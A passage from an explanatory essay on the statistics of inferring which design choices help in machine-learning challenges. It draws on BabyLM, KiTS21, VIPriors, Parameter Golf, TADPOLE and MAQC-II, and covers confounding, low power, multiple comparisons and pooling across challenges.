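The first survey included so few winners that the researchers ran a second one, asking winners which decisions had mattered. They received 38 responses, covering about two thirds of the challenges at each conference. This second survey took place after the results were known and included no losing teams, so it's a different kind of evidence from the mixed models. Its percentages describe winners but can't show how they differed from other teams.

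All 38 winners had used data augmentation. This sounds impressive until one learns that 85% of the respondents in the first survey had used it too. Bayes' rule shows how much a team's use of a technique should change the estimate of its chances:

$$P(\text{win}\mid\text{used}) = P(\text{win}) \times \frac{P(\text{used}\mid\text{win})}{P(\text{used})}$$

In a competition with 12 teams, the average team has a 1 in 12 chance of winning, or 8.3%. All winners used augmentation, but so did 85% of all respondents, so a team that uses it has a chance of 8.3% × 1.00 / 0.85 = 9.8%. Post-processing, which means cleaning up the network's output, is a better predictor of winning, even though fewer winners used it. It was used by 66% of winners and 48% of all respondents, so a team that uses it has an 11.5% chance.

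The gap between 85% and 100% is probably not due to chance. If each winner had an 85% chance of using augmentation, all 38 would do so only about 0.2% of the time. But the two surveys covered different sets of teams, and a team that skips something so standard may be inexperienced in other ways. The figure is good evidence that strong teams normally use augmentation, but we can infer little from it about why they won. The same applies to the guardrail code that nearly everyone used in AssetOpsBench.

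Of the 38 winners, 63% trained their network on several related tasks at once, and 61% split the problem into stages, such as finding an organ before outlining it. Here too, readers can't tell whether either design is unusual without the corresponding percentages for losing teams.

Winners also rated general strategies for success, giving the highest scores to analysing and handling failures, knowing the state of the art and taking the metrics into account when designing the method. In free-text answers they stressed careful internal validation, and some advised choosing mature architectures over fashionable new ones.

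These accounts are limited evidence of what leads to a high rank. A winning developer can reliably report whether the team used an ensemble, but not where it would have finished without one. The study didn't ask losing teams, which may have done the same things and recommended them just as warmly. The list of strategies also came from researchers in the study who had won several challenges, so although winners could add their own ideas, they started from what earlier winners believed.

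Most of the winners recommended including biologists or clinicians in the team, although most had not included any themselves. This may still be good advice, because many teams have no clinician to ask, but it can't explain why the teams without them won.

The advice about studying failures has better support, because winners reported spending twice the share of their time on it, and they reported this before they knew the result. Following it also takes little extra time, since going from 5% to 10% of an 80-hour project adds four hours. But causation could run the other way, because a team whose system works early has more time left to look at its remaining mistakes.

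In a separate survey, several organisers reported that the methods submitted to their competitions were similar and performed alike, sometimes with scores that differed only in the fourth decimal place. Differences this small may leave little for any factor to explain. Luck with the test cases may decide who comes first, and a questionnaire about working habits would not detect that.

### Regression on scores in the BabyLM challenge

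BabyLM offers better conditions for this kind of analysis. Participants train a language model on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child hears by the age of 13 but thousands of times less than large language models typically use. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) used mixed-effects models to analyse 64 language models from 31 participants. They had fewer participants than the imaging survey, but their outcome was a score rather than a yes-or-no result, so they could distinguish a model that narrowly lost from one that failed completely. The language models also came from one challenge with shared tests, so the researchers didn't have to compare results from tasks as different as analysing liver tumours and surgical videos.

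The coefficients are in points of the average test score:

| Factor | What it means | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset creation | Assembling new training text | +4.8 |
| Training objective | Changing what the model learns to predict | +4.5 |
| Architectural innovation | Changing the design of the network | +3.5 |
| Training compute | Calculations used in training, per unit of the logarithm | +2.7 |
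| Curriculum learning | Presenting the text in a planned order, such as easy to hard | −3.6 |
| Linguistic bias | Building knowledge about language into the model or its training | −7.3 |

The backbone, the standard architecture a participant started from, had no significant effect. This is consistent with the positive coefficient for architectural innovation, because participants who start from the same backbone can differ in whether they modify it.

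Because the compute coefficient applies to the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by a given factor always goes with the same gain. A tenfold increase goes with 2.7 points if the logarithm is to base 10, or 6.2 points if it is the natural logarithm. Either way, the same gain costs far more for a team that starts with a lot of compute.

The winning submission, GPT-BERT, fits the pattern because it changed the training objective. Language models usually learn either to predict the next word, as GPT models do, or to fill in hidden words, as BERT models do. GPT-BERT learned to do both. But it is one of the 64 models used to estimate the 4.5-point coefficient, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. With so few models, a few successful ones can also account for much of a coefficient.

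### What the BabyLM coefficients can and can't show

The linguistic-bias coefficient is the largest in the table, but it doesn't show that linguistic knowledge makes language models worse. BabyLM attracts researchers who want to understand how children learn, and some of them may care more about testing an idea than about the score. If they also tune their models less and train them for less time, the coefficient includes some of the effect of those choices.

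Curriculum learning was also popular in the first BabyLM challenge in 2023, but *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes these attempts as largely unsuccessful. One of the 2023 teams tested a variety of curricula against models trained without one and found few improvements. Unlike a comparison between participants, this experiment kept the team the same, and it suggests that the typical curriculum has an effect near zero. Some of the 3.6-point disadvantage in 2024 may therefore come from the participants who chose curriculum learning rather than from the method.

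Participants chose the labels that described their own work, so one team may call a small adjustment an architectural innovation while another doesn't think it worth mentioning. If teams are more likely to claim an innovation when the change has worked, the labels will make such changes look more effective than they are.

Self-reported scores can be wrong too. Hu and colleagues note that participants' reported scores on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, fell after rescoring. It is easy to run a test slightly differently than its designers intended, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. But organisers who plan to use scores as the outcome of a regression should compute the scores themselves.

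### Compute and a change in the rules

In response to the compute finding, BabyLM's organisers began in 2025 to limit how many words a model may see in training, counting repeats. The limit is 100 million words in the smallest track and one billion in the others, which for most participants means ten epochs, or passes over the training text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that more epochs had improved performance in 2024, which gave groups with large computers a significant advantage. They also argue that no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times.

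The limit remained in 2026. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) cite the link between compute and performance as one reason for it. They did not cap compute itself, because participants would find calculations harder to count than words, and the extra work might discourage some from entering. By some estimates, BabyLM submissions also use no more computation than a child's brain. Gul and colleagues concede that a rich group can still try many more settings before its final training run, but once it has found a good recipe, others can at least afford to reproduce it.

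More compute probably improves results directly, since training for longer often improves a model until it starts to memorise its data. The compute limit should therefore help make the competition more equal. However, the best-known BabyLM example is weaker evidence that compute helps than it first appears.

That example is ELC-BERT, the highest-performing submission of 2023. Its designers changed the usual BERT architecture so that each layer can choose how much to use the output of every earlier layer. They also trained it for more than 2,000 epochs, while most other participants reported about 20. In *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture*, Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed (2025) trained the same architecture again, mostly with much less compute. A selection of their runs shows what happened:

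| Run | Examples per update | Epochs | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,096 | over 2,000 | 80.0 | 73.7 | 29.4 |
| Small | 32 | 7 | 50.2 | 57.9 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 384 | 41 | 50.5 | 63.2 | 43.7 |
| Large | 8,096 | 1,736 | 49.0 | 63.6 | 39.3 |

BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, GLUE tests language understanding, and MSGS tests what kind of rule a model tends to infer from examples. With less compute, ELC-BERT's scores fell sharply on BLiMP and GLUE but rose on MSGS. Loáiciga and colleagues conclude that ELC-BERT's success depended largely on its computing resources, and that its architecture's advantage mostly disappears without them.

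The last row is a problem for this conclusion. That run used as many examples per update as the original and the same number of updates, so it had roughly the same amount of training, yet it scored 49.0 on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50. Something other than a lack of compute must explain that failure. Loáiciga and colleagues mention one possible cause. To save memory, they added up many small batches before each update, and the original developers' hardware, from another manufacturer, handles this step differently. Loáiciga's team also didn't adjust the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to suit the smaller batches.

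They also cite another group that trained ELC-BERT for only 20 epochs, about a hundredth of the original number, and saw accuracy drop by just two or three points. Compute probably helped ELC-BERT, as the 2024 regression would predict, but these reruns are poor evidence that it was the main reason for the win. A clean test would train ELC-BERT and an ordinary BERT model on the same hardware, with both small and large amounts of compute.

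The results after the rule change don't settle the matter either. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no "complete correlation" between compute and performance, and the most effective submissions changed the architecture, the training objective or the training procedure. However, the limit made submissions more alike in compute, and a factor that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in scores, however strong its effect. The organisers can still defend the limit because children don't reread the same texts hundreds of times.

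### Larger ensembles in data-efficient vision challenges

Ensembles were more common among the winners in the imaging survey, and they also went with better scores in the VIPriors challenges. From 2020 to 2023, participants in these challenges had to train vision systems on small data sets, without any pre-training on other data. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) reviewed all four editions in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*. For image classification, object detection and segmentation, they plotted each submission's score against the number of different kinds of network in its ensemble. In all three tasks, submissions with more kinds of network tended to score higher, as did those with more types of data augmentation.

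There is a mathematical reason to expect an ensemble to help. If k models make errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, then the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models lowers the variance to 60% of a single model's. Averaging twenty lowers it only to 52.5%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging five models lowers it to 36%. It therefore makes sense to combine different kinds of network, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

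The formula makes a causal effect believable, but the plots don't show how large it is. Bruintjes and colleagues fitted lines to only 15 to 18 submissions per task and reported no significance tests. They also warn that the small number of competitors limits confidence in general claims. A team that can train ten networks probably has more computers and time than a team that trains one, and it may have used them to improve each network as well.

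To qualify for the final ranking, submissions also had to include a technical report, and only 50 of the 248 entries across the three plotted tasks did. Teams with weak results have little reason to write a report, so the plots may leave out large ensembles that performed poorly.

The winners of every edition of the segmentation task had also invented a method that used prior knowledge of the problem, as the organisers had hoped. Yet Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that ensembles and augmentation contributed most to success overall. They suspect that teams prefer these techniques because they take much less effort than inventing a new method. An ablation of the winning segmentation systems would show how many points each part added.

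### When a useless technique looks effective

The VIPriors submissions span several years, and the best results improved with almost every edition. Any technique that became popular over the same period would correlate with higher scores, whether or not it helped. A much larger challenge shows how strong this effect can be.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched Parameter Golf, a challenge to train the best possible language model that, together with its code, fits into 16 megabytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Submissions were public, and participants copied each other's improvements within days. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 1,430 scored submissions and searched their descriptions for 84 techniques. For each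 technique, they subtracted the average score of the submissions that used it from the average score of those that didn't.

A useless technique can appear to help if it is used mostly in later, better submissions. Suppose 700 early submissions average 1.20 bits per byte, 700 late ones average 1.08, and half of the late ones use a new technique that has no effect. The submissions that use it average 1.08, while the rest average 1.16 because they include all the early ones. The technique therefore appears to reduce bits per byte by 0.08, about half of the progress the real challenge made in six weeks.

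To reduce this bias, Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the comparison among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, and most of the apparent gains vanished. GPTQ, a method for compressing a model's weights, was associated with an improvement of 0.155 across all submissions, but its estimated effect among the competitive ones was slightly negative.

GPTQ may still work. Most competitive submissions used it, so there were few good ones without it for comparison. Most of the 429 scores also lie between 1.05 and 1.10, so no technique could easily show an effect of 0.155 within that group, even if it had one. Selecting submissions by score adds a bias, because any otherwise mediocre systems that GPTQ lifts over the threshold worsen the average of its users. The first comparison probably overstates the value of popular techniques and the second understates it.

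Participants also tended to combine certain techniques. Two changes to the network's layers, depth recurrence and parallel residuals, appeared in the same submission 1.8 times as often as they would have if chosen independently. This makes their effects hard to separate, even with hundreds of submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that only a controlled ablation would show what each one causes.

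N-gram backoff, which predicts the next piece of text from how often short sequences have occurred, seemed to pass the stricter comparison easily. Among the competitive submissions, it had an advantage of 0.080, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.10. Paudel and Sheshappanavar treat it as the clearest case of a technique that helps even a strong system.

This finding, however, depends on self-reported scores. Every submission in the group scored below 1.10, so the average without n-gram backoff was also below 1.10, and an advantage of 0.080 puts the average with it below 1.02. Participants who used the technique therefore reported, on average, a better score than the best OpenAI had verified by the deadline, which was 1.058.

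Some of these scores may be genuine, since combining such counts with a neural network has worked before. But Paudel and Sheshappanavar had already excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 because they suspected the models had seen the validation data, and a milder leak could produce a score just under 1.02. About 5% of the competitive submissions, or roughly 20, use n-gram backoff. Rerunning them would take a few hours of computing time and would be worth doing before anyone copies the technique.

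## Why do few submissions make such an analysis hard?

Few challenges receive nearly as many scored submissions as Parameter Golf's 1,430. The median biomedical imaging competition has 12 teams and 102 test cases, and some have thousands of cases. Researchers therefore usually have far more data on which images are hard than on which designs work.

*The KiTS21 Challenge* (Heller, Isensee and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference between analysing scans and analysing submissions. KiTS21, the 2021 sequel to the kidney tumour challenge, ranked 25 submissions on 100 scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. For each scan, Heller and colleagues averaged the tumour Dice of the five best submissions, and they fitted a regression to the 100 averages. With the other factors held equal, the average was 0.119 lower for non-white patients (p = 0.005), 0.078 higher for women (p = 0.022)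 and 0.016 higher for each extra centimetre of tumour (p = 0.048). To compare the 25 submissions, they read every team's paper and published a table showing which of 11 common methods each submission had used, but they reported no regression or p-values.

When they repeated the regression for the two submissions that used transformers, the coefficient for non-white patients was only −0.006 (p = 0.90), and they suggested that transformers might be more robust to differences between groups of patients. Two submissions, which came 10th and 22nd, are very weak evidence about transformers in general, although the 100 scans are decent evidence about those two.

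### Why more test cases hardly help

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pre-training helps, and compares the mean score of k submissions that use it with the mean score of k that don't, on n test cases. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of true quality among submissions that made the same choice about pre-training. These submissions still vary in quality because their teams did many other things differently. The other term, σ, is the variation in a submission's score from case to case that remains after allowing for how hard each case is for all submissions.

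If τ is 0.03, σ is 0.15 and each group has five submissions, the standard error with 100 test cases is 0.021. With 10,000 cases it is still 0.019, because extra cases reduce only the second term. With the original 100 cases but ten submissions in each group, it would be 0.015. Organisers can often find more scans, but they can't easily double the number of teams.

### The smallest possible p-value

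A permutation test on ranks shows how little can be concluded from a few submissions. If a method makes no difference, the submissions that use it are equally likely to occupy any set of places in the ranking. The p-value is the share of all arrangements that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

With five submissions, as in the ROBUST-MIS analysis, two users of a method can occupy ten different pairs of places in the ranking. The two most extreme pairs are first and second, and fourth and fifth. A two-sided test counts both, so the p-value can't be below 2/10, however good the method is.

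A researcher who tests several factors needs an even smaller p-value. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less. The table shows the most factors a researcher could test and still get a significant result for a method whose users took all the top places.

| Submissions | Users of the method | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most factors with Bonferroni |
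|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | none |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 66 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 23 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.08 | none |

If ten submissions split evenly on a factor and all five with it outperform all five without it, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. Even this perfect separation would not be significant after correcting for seven factors, which lowers the threshold to 0.0071.

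The last row of the table describes the winner of KiTS21, the only submission trained with a surface loss, which penalises errors that lie far from the tumour's surface. Its designers added this loss to suit one of the challenge's two metrics, and it may well have helped them win. But when only one of 25 submissions uses a method, the p-value can't be below 0.08, even if that submission comes first.

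Strong associations can still show up in a field of this size. Ten of the 25 submissions used nnU-Net, the segmentation toolkit, and they finished 1st to 4th, 6th, 7th, 9th, 11th, 13th and 14th. A rank test on those places gives p < 0.001, which is significant even after correcting for all 11 methods. Heller and colleagues argue that the main scientific value of challenges is comparing design decisions across many teams. This result partly supports them, though it doesn't show that nnU-Net caused the high ranks.

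### Power and the price of testing many factors

The submissions that use a method rarely take all the top ranks, so the probability of detecting a more ordinary effect, called statistical power, matters more. A gain of 0.8 standard deviations is conventionally called a large effect. If submissions' mean Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, this is a gain of 0.024. With ten submissions that use the method and ten that don't, a t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 26 submissions in each group. With a Bonferroni correction for testing seven factors, the power with ten in each group falls to about 14%.

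Low power also makes significant results misleading. When comparing two groups of ten submissions, a difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.8, every positive estimate that passes the test is too high. A team that copies a method because of such a result should expect a smaller gain than the published one.

Without a correction, a hundred independent tests of factors that have no effect produce five false positives on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%.

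The organisers of TADPOLE, a challenge on forecasting the course of Alzheimer's disease, showed how well chance can do over many attempts. *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) reports the best result on each measure from 100 random forecasts, made by adding noise to a very simple one. For patients' scores on a cognitive test, the best random forecast was off by 4.52 points on average, compared with 4.70 for the best forecast from any participant.

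Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against such chance findings but greatly reduces statistical power. In the survey of imaging competitions, 64% of the 22 winners said they had been determined to win, compared with 40% of the others. If these were the true percentages, a simple comparison of 22 winners with 227 others would find a significant difference about 61% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for 100 parameters would lower the threshold to 0.0005 and the power to about 11%. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 80 winners, or the winner of every competition in the study.

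### When good teams make their methods look good

More submissions would increase statistical power, but they wouldn't remove confounding by skill. Suppose half the teams are strong and score 0.05 higher than the weak ones whatever method they use. If 80% of the strong teams and 20% of the weak ones adopt a useless method, its users will score 0.03 higher on average than the other teams. With a thousand teams, a researcher could estimate this difference precisely, but it would still be due to skill and not the method.

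The best evidence that skill can matter this much comes from *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010), a large project on gene activity. The MAQC Consortium gave 36 teams the same six data sets and asked them to predict 13 outcomes, such as liver damage in rats and survival in cancer patients. The teams ranged from experienced analysts to graduate students with little experience, and they built more than 30,000 models. The consortium scored the models on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Seventeen teams attempted every outcome. Excluding two outcomes that the organisers had assigned at random, these teams' average scores for the models they nominated as their best ranged from 0.26 to 0.53.

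Some of this gap had little to do with the choice of method. One outcome was the sex of patients with a bone-marrow cancer, which is easy to tell from gene activity. The median team scored 0.83 on it, but one team scored 0.05, probably because of a clerical or similar error.

Four teams also got quite different results from the same algorithm, k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a patient from the k most similar patients. One team fixed k at 3 for every outcome, while another tried values from 3 to 15. A regression with "k-nearest neighbours" as a factor would treat the four teams' methods as the same. The consortium had asked all teams for a detailed, standardised description of their methods, but found that these descriptions still left out many important settings.

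Resources can confound a comparison just as skill can. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* estimated the effect of compute in one regression and the effects of the participants' approaches in another, so the 4.5-point gain for a new training objective is not adjusted for compute. If participants who changed the objective also trained for longer, some of the gain is due to the longer training.

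### Methods that travel together and methods everyone uses

The table of methods itself shows some confounding. In KiTS21, three submissions first trained their network on other data (pre-training), and they came 2nd, 4th and 6th. All three also used nnU-Net. A permutation test for pre-training gives a p-value of 0.02 across all 25 submissions, which looks promising for a single method, but 0.27 among the ten that used nnU-Net. No submission pre-trained a network without nnU-Net, so the ranking can't show whether pre-training helps other systems.

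Attention mechanisms, which let a network weigh some parts of an image more heavily than others, present the opposite problem. None of the seven submissions with attention mechanisms used nnU-Net.

| Group in KiTS21 | Submissions | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 10 | 7.0 |
| Attention | 7 | 16.1 |
| Neither | 8 | 17.8 |

Submissions with attention had a worse average rank than the others (16.1 against 11.8), but only because the others included submissions that used nnU-Net. Those with attention ranked slightly better than the eight that used neither attention nor nnU-Net, though a difference this small means little with so few submissions.

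Eleven methods can be combined in 2,048 ways, and 25 submissions cover too few of these combinations for a regression to separate every method's effect from the others'. nnU-Net also combines multiple design choices, which is why Bassi and colleagues could not say what made it successful.

Methods that nearly everyone uses are just as hard to assess. Twenty of the 25 submissions trained with a Dice loss, which rewards the network directly for overlap with the reference, leaving only five without it for comparison. If all 25 had used it, its column in the regression would be all ones, the same as the intercept, and its effect would be impossible to estimate.

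### Several entries from one team

Counting entries rather than teams can make a challenge look more informative than it is. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), on training small language models for Chinese, had 18 teams in its final stage, but its evaluation records contain 74 result files, including reruns. Two files from the same team may differ in only one setting, and both depend on that team's skill, computers and mistakes.

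If n entries come in groups of m, and the scores of two entries from the same team have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent entries. For example, 60 entries from 20 teams with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 23. This applies to factors that are the same for all of a team's entries. If a team submits one version with ensembling and another without it, the comparison can be very informative.

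In TADPOLE, 33 teams submitted 58 forecasts based on patients' full medical histories. One team submitted six of these, all using the same types of model, and their scores for predicting diagnoses were all close to either 0.88 or 0.81. Another team's three forecasts had identical diagnosis scores. Marinescu and colleagues still fitted an ordinary regression that treated every forecast as independent.

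The regression also had 21 factors, such as the type of model, the kinds of patient data it used and how it filled in missing values, but just under 50 entries. With 50 entries, 21 factors of pure noise would explain 43% of the variation in scores on average. Marinescu and colleagues warn readers to interpret the results with care for this reason. Their more believable findings are supported by evidence from outside the challenge. For example, entries tended to predict diagnoses better if they used measurements from spinal fluid, which doctors already recognised as early signs of the disease.

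A follow-up study, *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, tested five algorithms on 2,312 people from three other data sets, whereas TADPOLE's own test had 219 people. That makes it a much better test of whether those five algorithms work on new patients. But three of the five were versions of TADPOLE's winner, so the extra patients add almost nothing to an analysis of the 21 factors.

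### When the regression itself breaks down

With too little data, the software may fail to fit a mixed model. It works by adjusting the estimates step by step until they stop changing. When different sets of values fit the data almost equally well, the estimates may never stop changing, which is called a failure to converge.

In analysing BabyLM's 64 models, Hu and colleagues left out all interactions between approaches because the regressions did not converge with them included. Even six approaches form 15 pairs, and few participants will have tried any particular pair. In a regression without interactions, a new training objective adds the same number of points with or without a new architecture. This assumption matters because the winning submission combined both.

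Logistic models can also fail because an odds ratio is infinite. In KiTS21, all of the top ten submissions used a Dice loss, as did ten of the other 15. The odds of reaching the top ten were therefore 10 to 10 with a Dice loss and 0 to 5 without it, which makes the odds ratio infinite. This problem is called separation, and *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* explains that it has two main causes, strong effects and a lack of data.

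An odds ratio can easily be infinite because there is too little data, so an infinite value is not necessarily strong evidence. If the five submissions without a Dice loss had been ranked at random, all five would have missed the top ten about 6% of the time.

Software may hide separation by printing an ordinary-looking estimate. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* points out that this estimate depends on when the program stopped, while the standard error grows towards infinity. An odds ratio in the thousands with a very wide confidence interval suggests separation.

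The usual remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. With a single yes-or-no factor, this amounts to adding half a submission to each of the four groups. The odds become 10.5 to 10.5 with the Dice loss and 0.5 to 5.5 without it, an odds ratio of 11. The estimate is still very uncertain because only five submissions did not use the loss.

In simulations and two real examples, *Bring More Data!* found that collecting more data until the separation disappears was also adequate, but less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data. Organisers can rarely collect more data anyway, because the contest is over.

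### Ten events per variable

A common rule of thumb is that a logistic model needs at least ten events for each variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* gives a more exact version:

$$\text{EPV} = \frac{\min(\text{events},\ \text{non-events})}{q}$$

where q is the number of parameters the model estimates. A factor with several categories needs more than one parameter, so a choice between five network types uses up four.

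By this rule, the 22 winners in the imaging survey would support a model with two parameters. For KiTS21, a model of who reached the top ten could include only one of the 11 methods, and including all of them would leave 0.9 events per variable.

Statisticians disagree about whether a model needs ten events per variable. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) noted that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported this minimum. Their own simulations showed that the problems with few events per variable also depend on other factors, such as the total sample size. How a study handles separation also affects its results, because a few separated data sets can dominate the average error.

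So a model may be fine with eight events per variable or inadequate with twelve. But this criticism is little reason to trust an analysis of a challenge with one event per variable. Firth's correction would produce finite estimates in that case, but it can't add information that the data lack.

Part of the shortage comes from the choice of outcome. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical research, the effective sample size is the size of the smaller group for a yes-or-no outcome and the total number of participants for a continuous one. A model of who won KiTS21 would therefore have an effective sample size of one, while a model of the scores would have 25, which is still a small sample for studying 11 methods.

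### Two ways to read a null result

If an analysis finds no significant effect of any design choice, there may have been too few submissions to detect effects that matter, or the effects may really be small because the submissions resemble each other. Eisenmann and colleagues attribute the lack of significant results in the imaging survey largely to the small sample, but some organisers reported near-identical submissions, which suggests that the effects may have been small.

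Hu and colleagues also offer both explanations for BabyLM, where no backbone architecture had a significant effect. The benefits may have been too weak to detect with 64 models, or different architectures may end up learning much the same thing. The estimates themselves were large:

| Backbone | Estimated effect in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.1 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | 8.5 | 0.07 |
| LTG-BERT | 8.5 | 0.06 |
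| Llama | 7.7 | 0.07 |

A p-value of 0.06 for an effect of 9.1 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 18.6. In the track for models trained on up to 100 million words, the winner scored 10.9 points more than the best baseline. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect and with an effect larger than the winner's lead. They can't support the claim that architecture hardly matters.

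Coefficients like these normally compare each architecture with one reference architecture. If these do, both explanations may be partly right, because the four architectures could be about equally good and all better than the reference.

The width of the confidence interval is the simplest way to tell the two explanations apart. If organisers decide beforehand that a Dice gain below 0.01 is unimportant, an interval from −0.004 to 0.006 would be good evidence that a method makes little difference. An interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would be too wide to show whether it does.

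The spread of the scores also sets a limit. If a share q of the submissions uses a method that adds d to the score, the method alone creates a standard deviation of

$$d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

between submissions. For a method that half of them use, this is d/2. If the submissions' true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.005, such a method can't be adding more than 0.01, unless its users have some other disadvantage that hides the gain. In KiTS19, Heller and colleagues found performance highly concentrated near the median submission, so there was little difference left to explain in the middle of that table. The ranks conceal this, because they are evenly spaced however close the scores are.

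A larger study can also help to distinguish low power from small effects. The estimated effects should stay about the same size while their intervals narrow if low power was the problem, but shrink towards zero if the effects are small. The MAQC project comes closest to such a study, since it had 30,000 models and a lack of them can hardly explain its results. The outcome being predicted accounted for more than 65% of the variation in scores and no other factor for as much as 8%, and the MAQC Consortium concluded that different approaches performed similarly. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice among standard methods mattered little for those data sets, although the models came from only 36 teams and were far from independent.

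## How can more be learned when submissions are few?

Organisers with a dozen submissions can also learn from other challenges where the same design questions came up, and from the many versions of a system that most teams try before the final one. They can also build further versions themselves.

### Pooling results from several challenges

Suppose four segmentation challenges each had five submissions with ensembling and five without. The organisers estimate that ensembling changes the Dice score by 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01 respectively, each with a standard error of about 0.021, as in the earlier example.

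Only the first is significant on its own, and only just. Averaging all four gives a gain of 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.01, but this assumes that ensembling helps equally in every challenge, which is unlikely if one is about livers and another about surgical video.

A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each challenge has its own true gain and that these gains follow a normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation it estimates from the data. It then moves each challenge's estimate part of the way towards the overall mean, which statisticians call partial pooling:

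$$\text{pooled estimate} = \bar d + \frac{v^2}{v^2+s^2}\,(d-\bar d)$$

Here d is the challenge's own estimate, s is its standard error, d̄ is the overall mean and v is the standard deviation of the true gains. The spread of the four estimates suggests that v is about 0.015, so each estimate moves about two-thirds of the way to the mean. The first falls from 0.05 to 0.03 and the last rises from −0.01 to 0.01. This adjustment counteracts the exaggeration that low power causes, because the most extreme estimates are usually extreme partly by chance.

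The standard error of the overall mean is the square root of (v² + s²) / J, where J is the number of challenges. That is 0.013 for four challenges, so the average gain of 0.02 could still be due to chance. With twenty challenges it would be 0.006, small enough to make a gain of 0.02 convincing. Thousands of teams in each of the four challenges would reduce it only to 0.0075, because four challenges provide little information about how much the gain varies from one task to the next.

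Organisers can also bring in outside knowledge as an informative prior, a statement made before anyone has seen the scores of which effects are plausible. Suppose earlier experiments suggest that ensembling adds about 0.01, give or take 0.01, and a new challenge gives an estimate of 0.05 with the usual standard error of 0.021. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate of 0.017. An organiser who had expected no gain, with the same uncertainty, would get 0.009. With so few submissions the prior matters more than the data, so organisers should choose it before the scores arrive and show how the result changes under a different prior.

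Pooling challenges cannot remove confounding by skill, and neither can adding teams to one challenge. If the pooled challenges are successive editions of the same one, the model needs terms for team and edition, because the same teams may return and scores tend to rise from year to year. The factor must also mean the same thing in every challenge, which is hard to ensure when each organiser describes methods differently.

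### Using every attempt

Most challenges also produce many more scores than appear in the final table. LUMIR, a 2024 image-registration challenge, is one example. Its systems had to deform one brain scan so that its anatomy lined up with another's. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants and organisers had made 319 attempts on the challenge website by the end of August 2025, 305 of them successful. The 11 teams in the final evaluation made 190 attempts, the organisers made 3, and people who did not take part in it made the other 126. One team, VROC, made 50.

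These attempts contain much less information than 319 separate systems would, because a team's second attempt is usually its first with a few changes. If the scores of two attempts by the same team have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula for grouped entries, the 186 successful attempts by the 11 teams contain about as much information as 13 independent ones, and VROC's 50 contain as much as 1.24. These reduced numbers apply when studying anything a team never changes, such as its experience or the basic design of its network.

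A team's successive attempts are more useful for studying what it changed than what it kept the same. A mixed model can combine before-and-after comparisons from many teams by giving each team its own starting level.

But teams learn as they go. A team might make ten attempts, using ensembling from the sixth onwards, and average 0.76 before the change and 0.78 after it. If its other improvements add 0.002 per attempt, they account for 0.01 of the difference, half of the apparent gain. The model therefore needs a term for time, though this term can't separate the effect of ensembling from that of another big change made on the same day.

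Teams also choose their next attempt based on their last score, which is partly luck. Marot and colleagues describe a contest participant who set up a program to resubmit slightly altered versions five times a day, the maximum allowed. The participant finished first in the public table but seventh on the private test data. An analyst who treated every small rise in that public score as an improvement would mostly be studying noise. Organisers can avoid this by rescoring old attempts on the private data, provided they have kept the outputs or the code.

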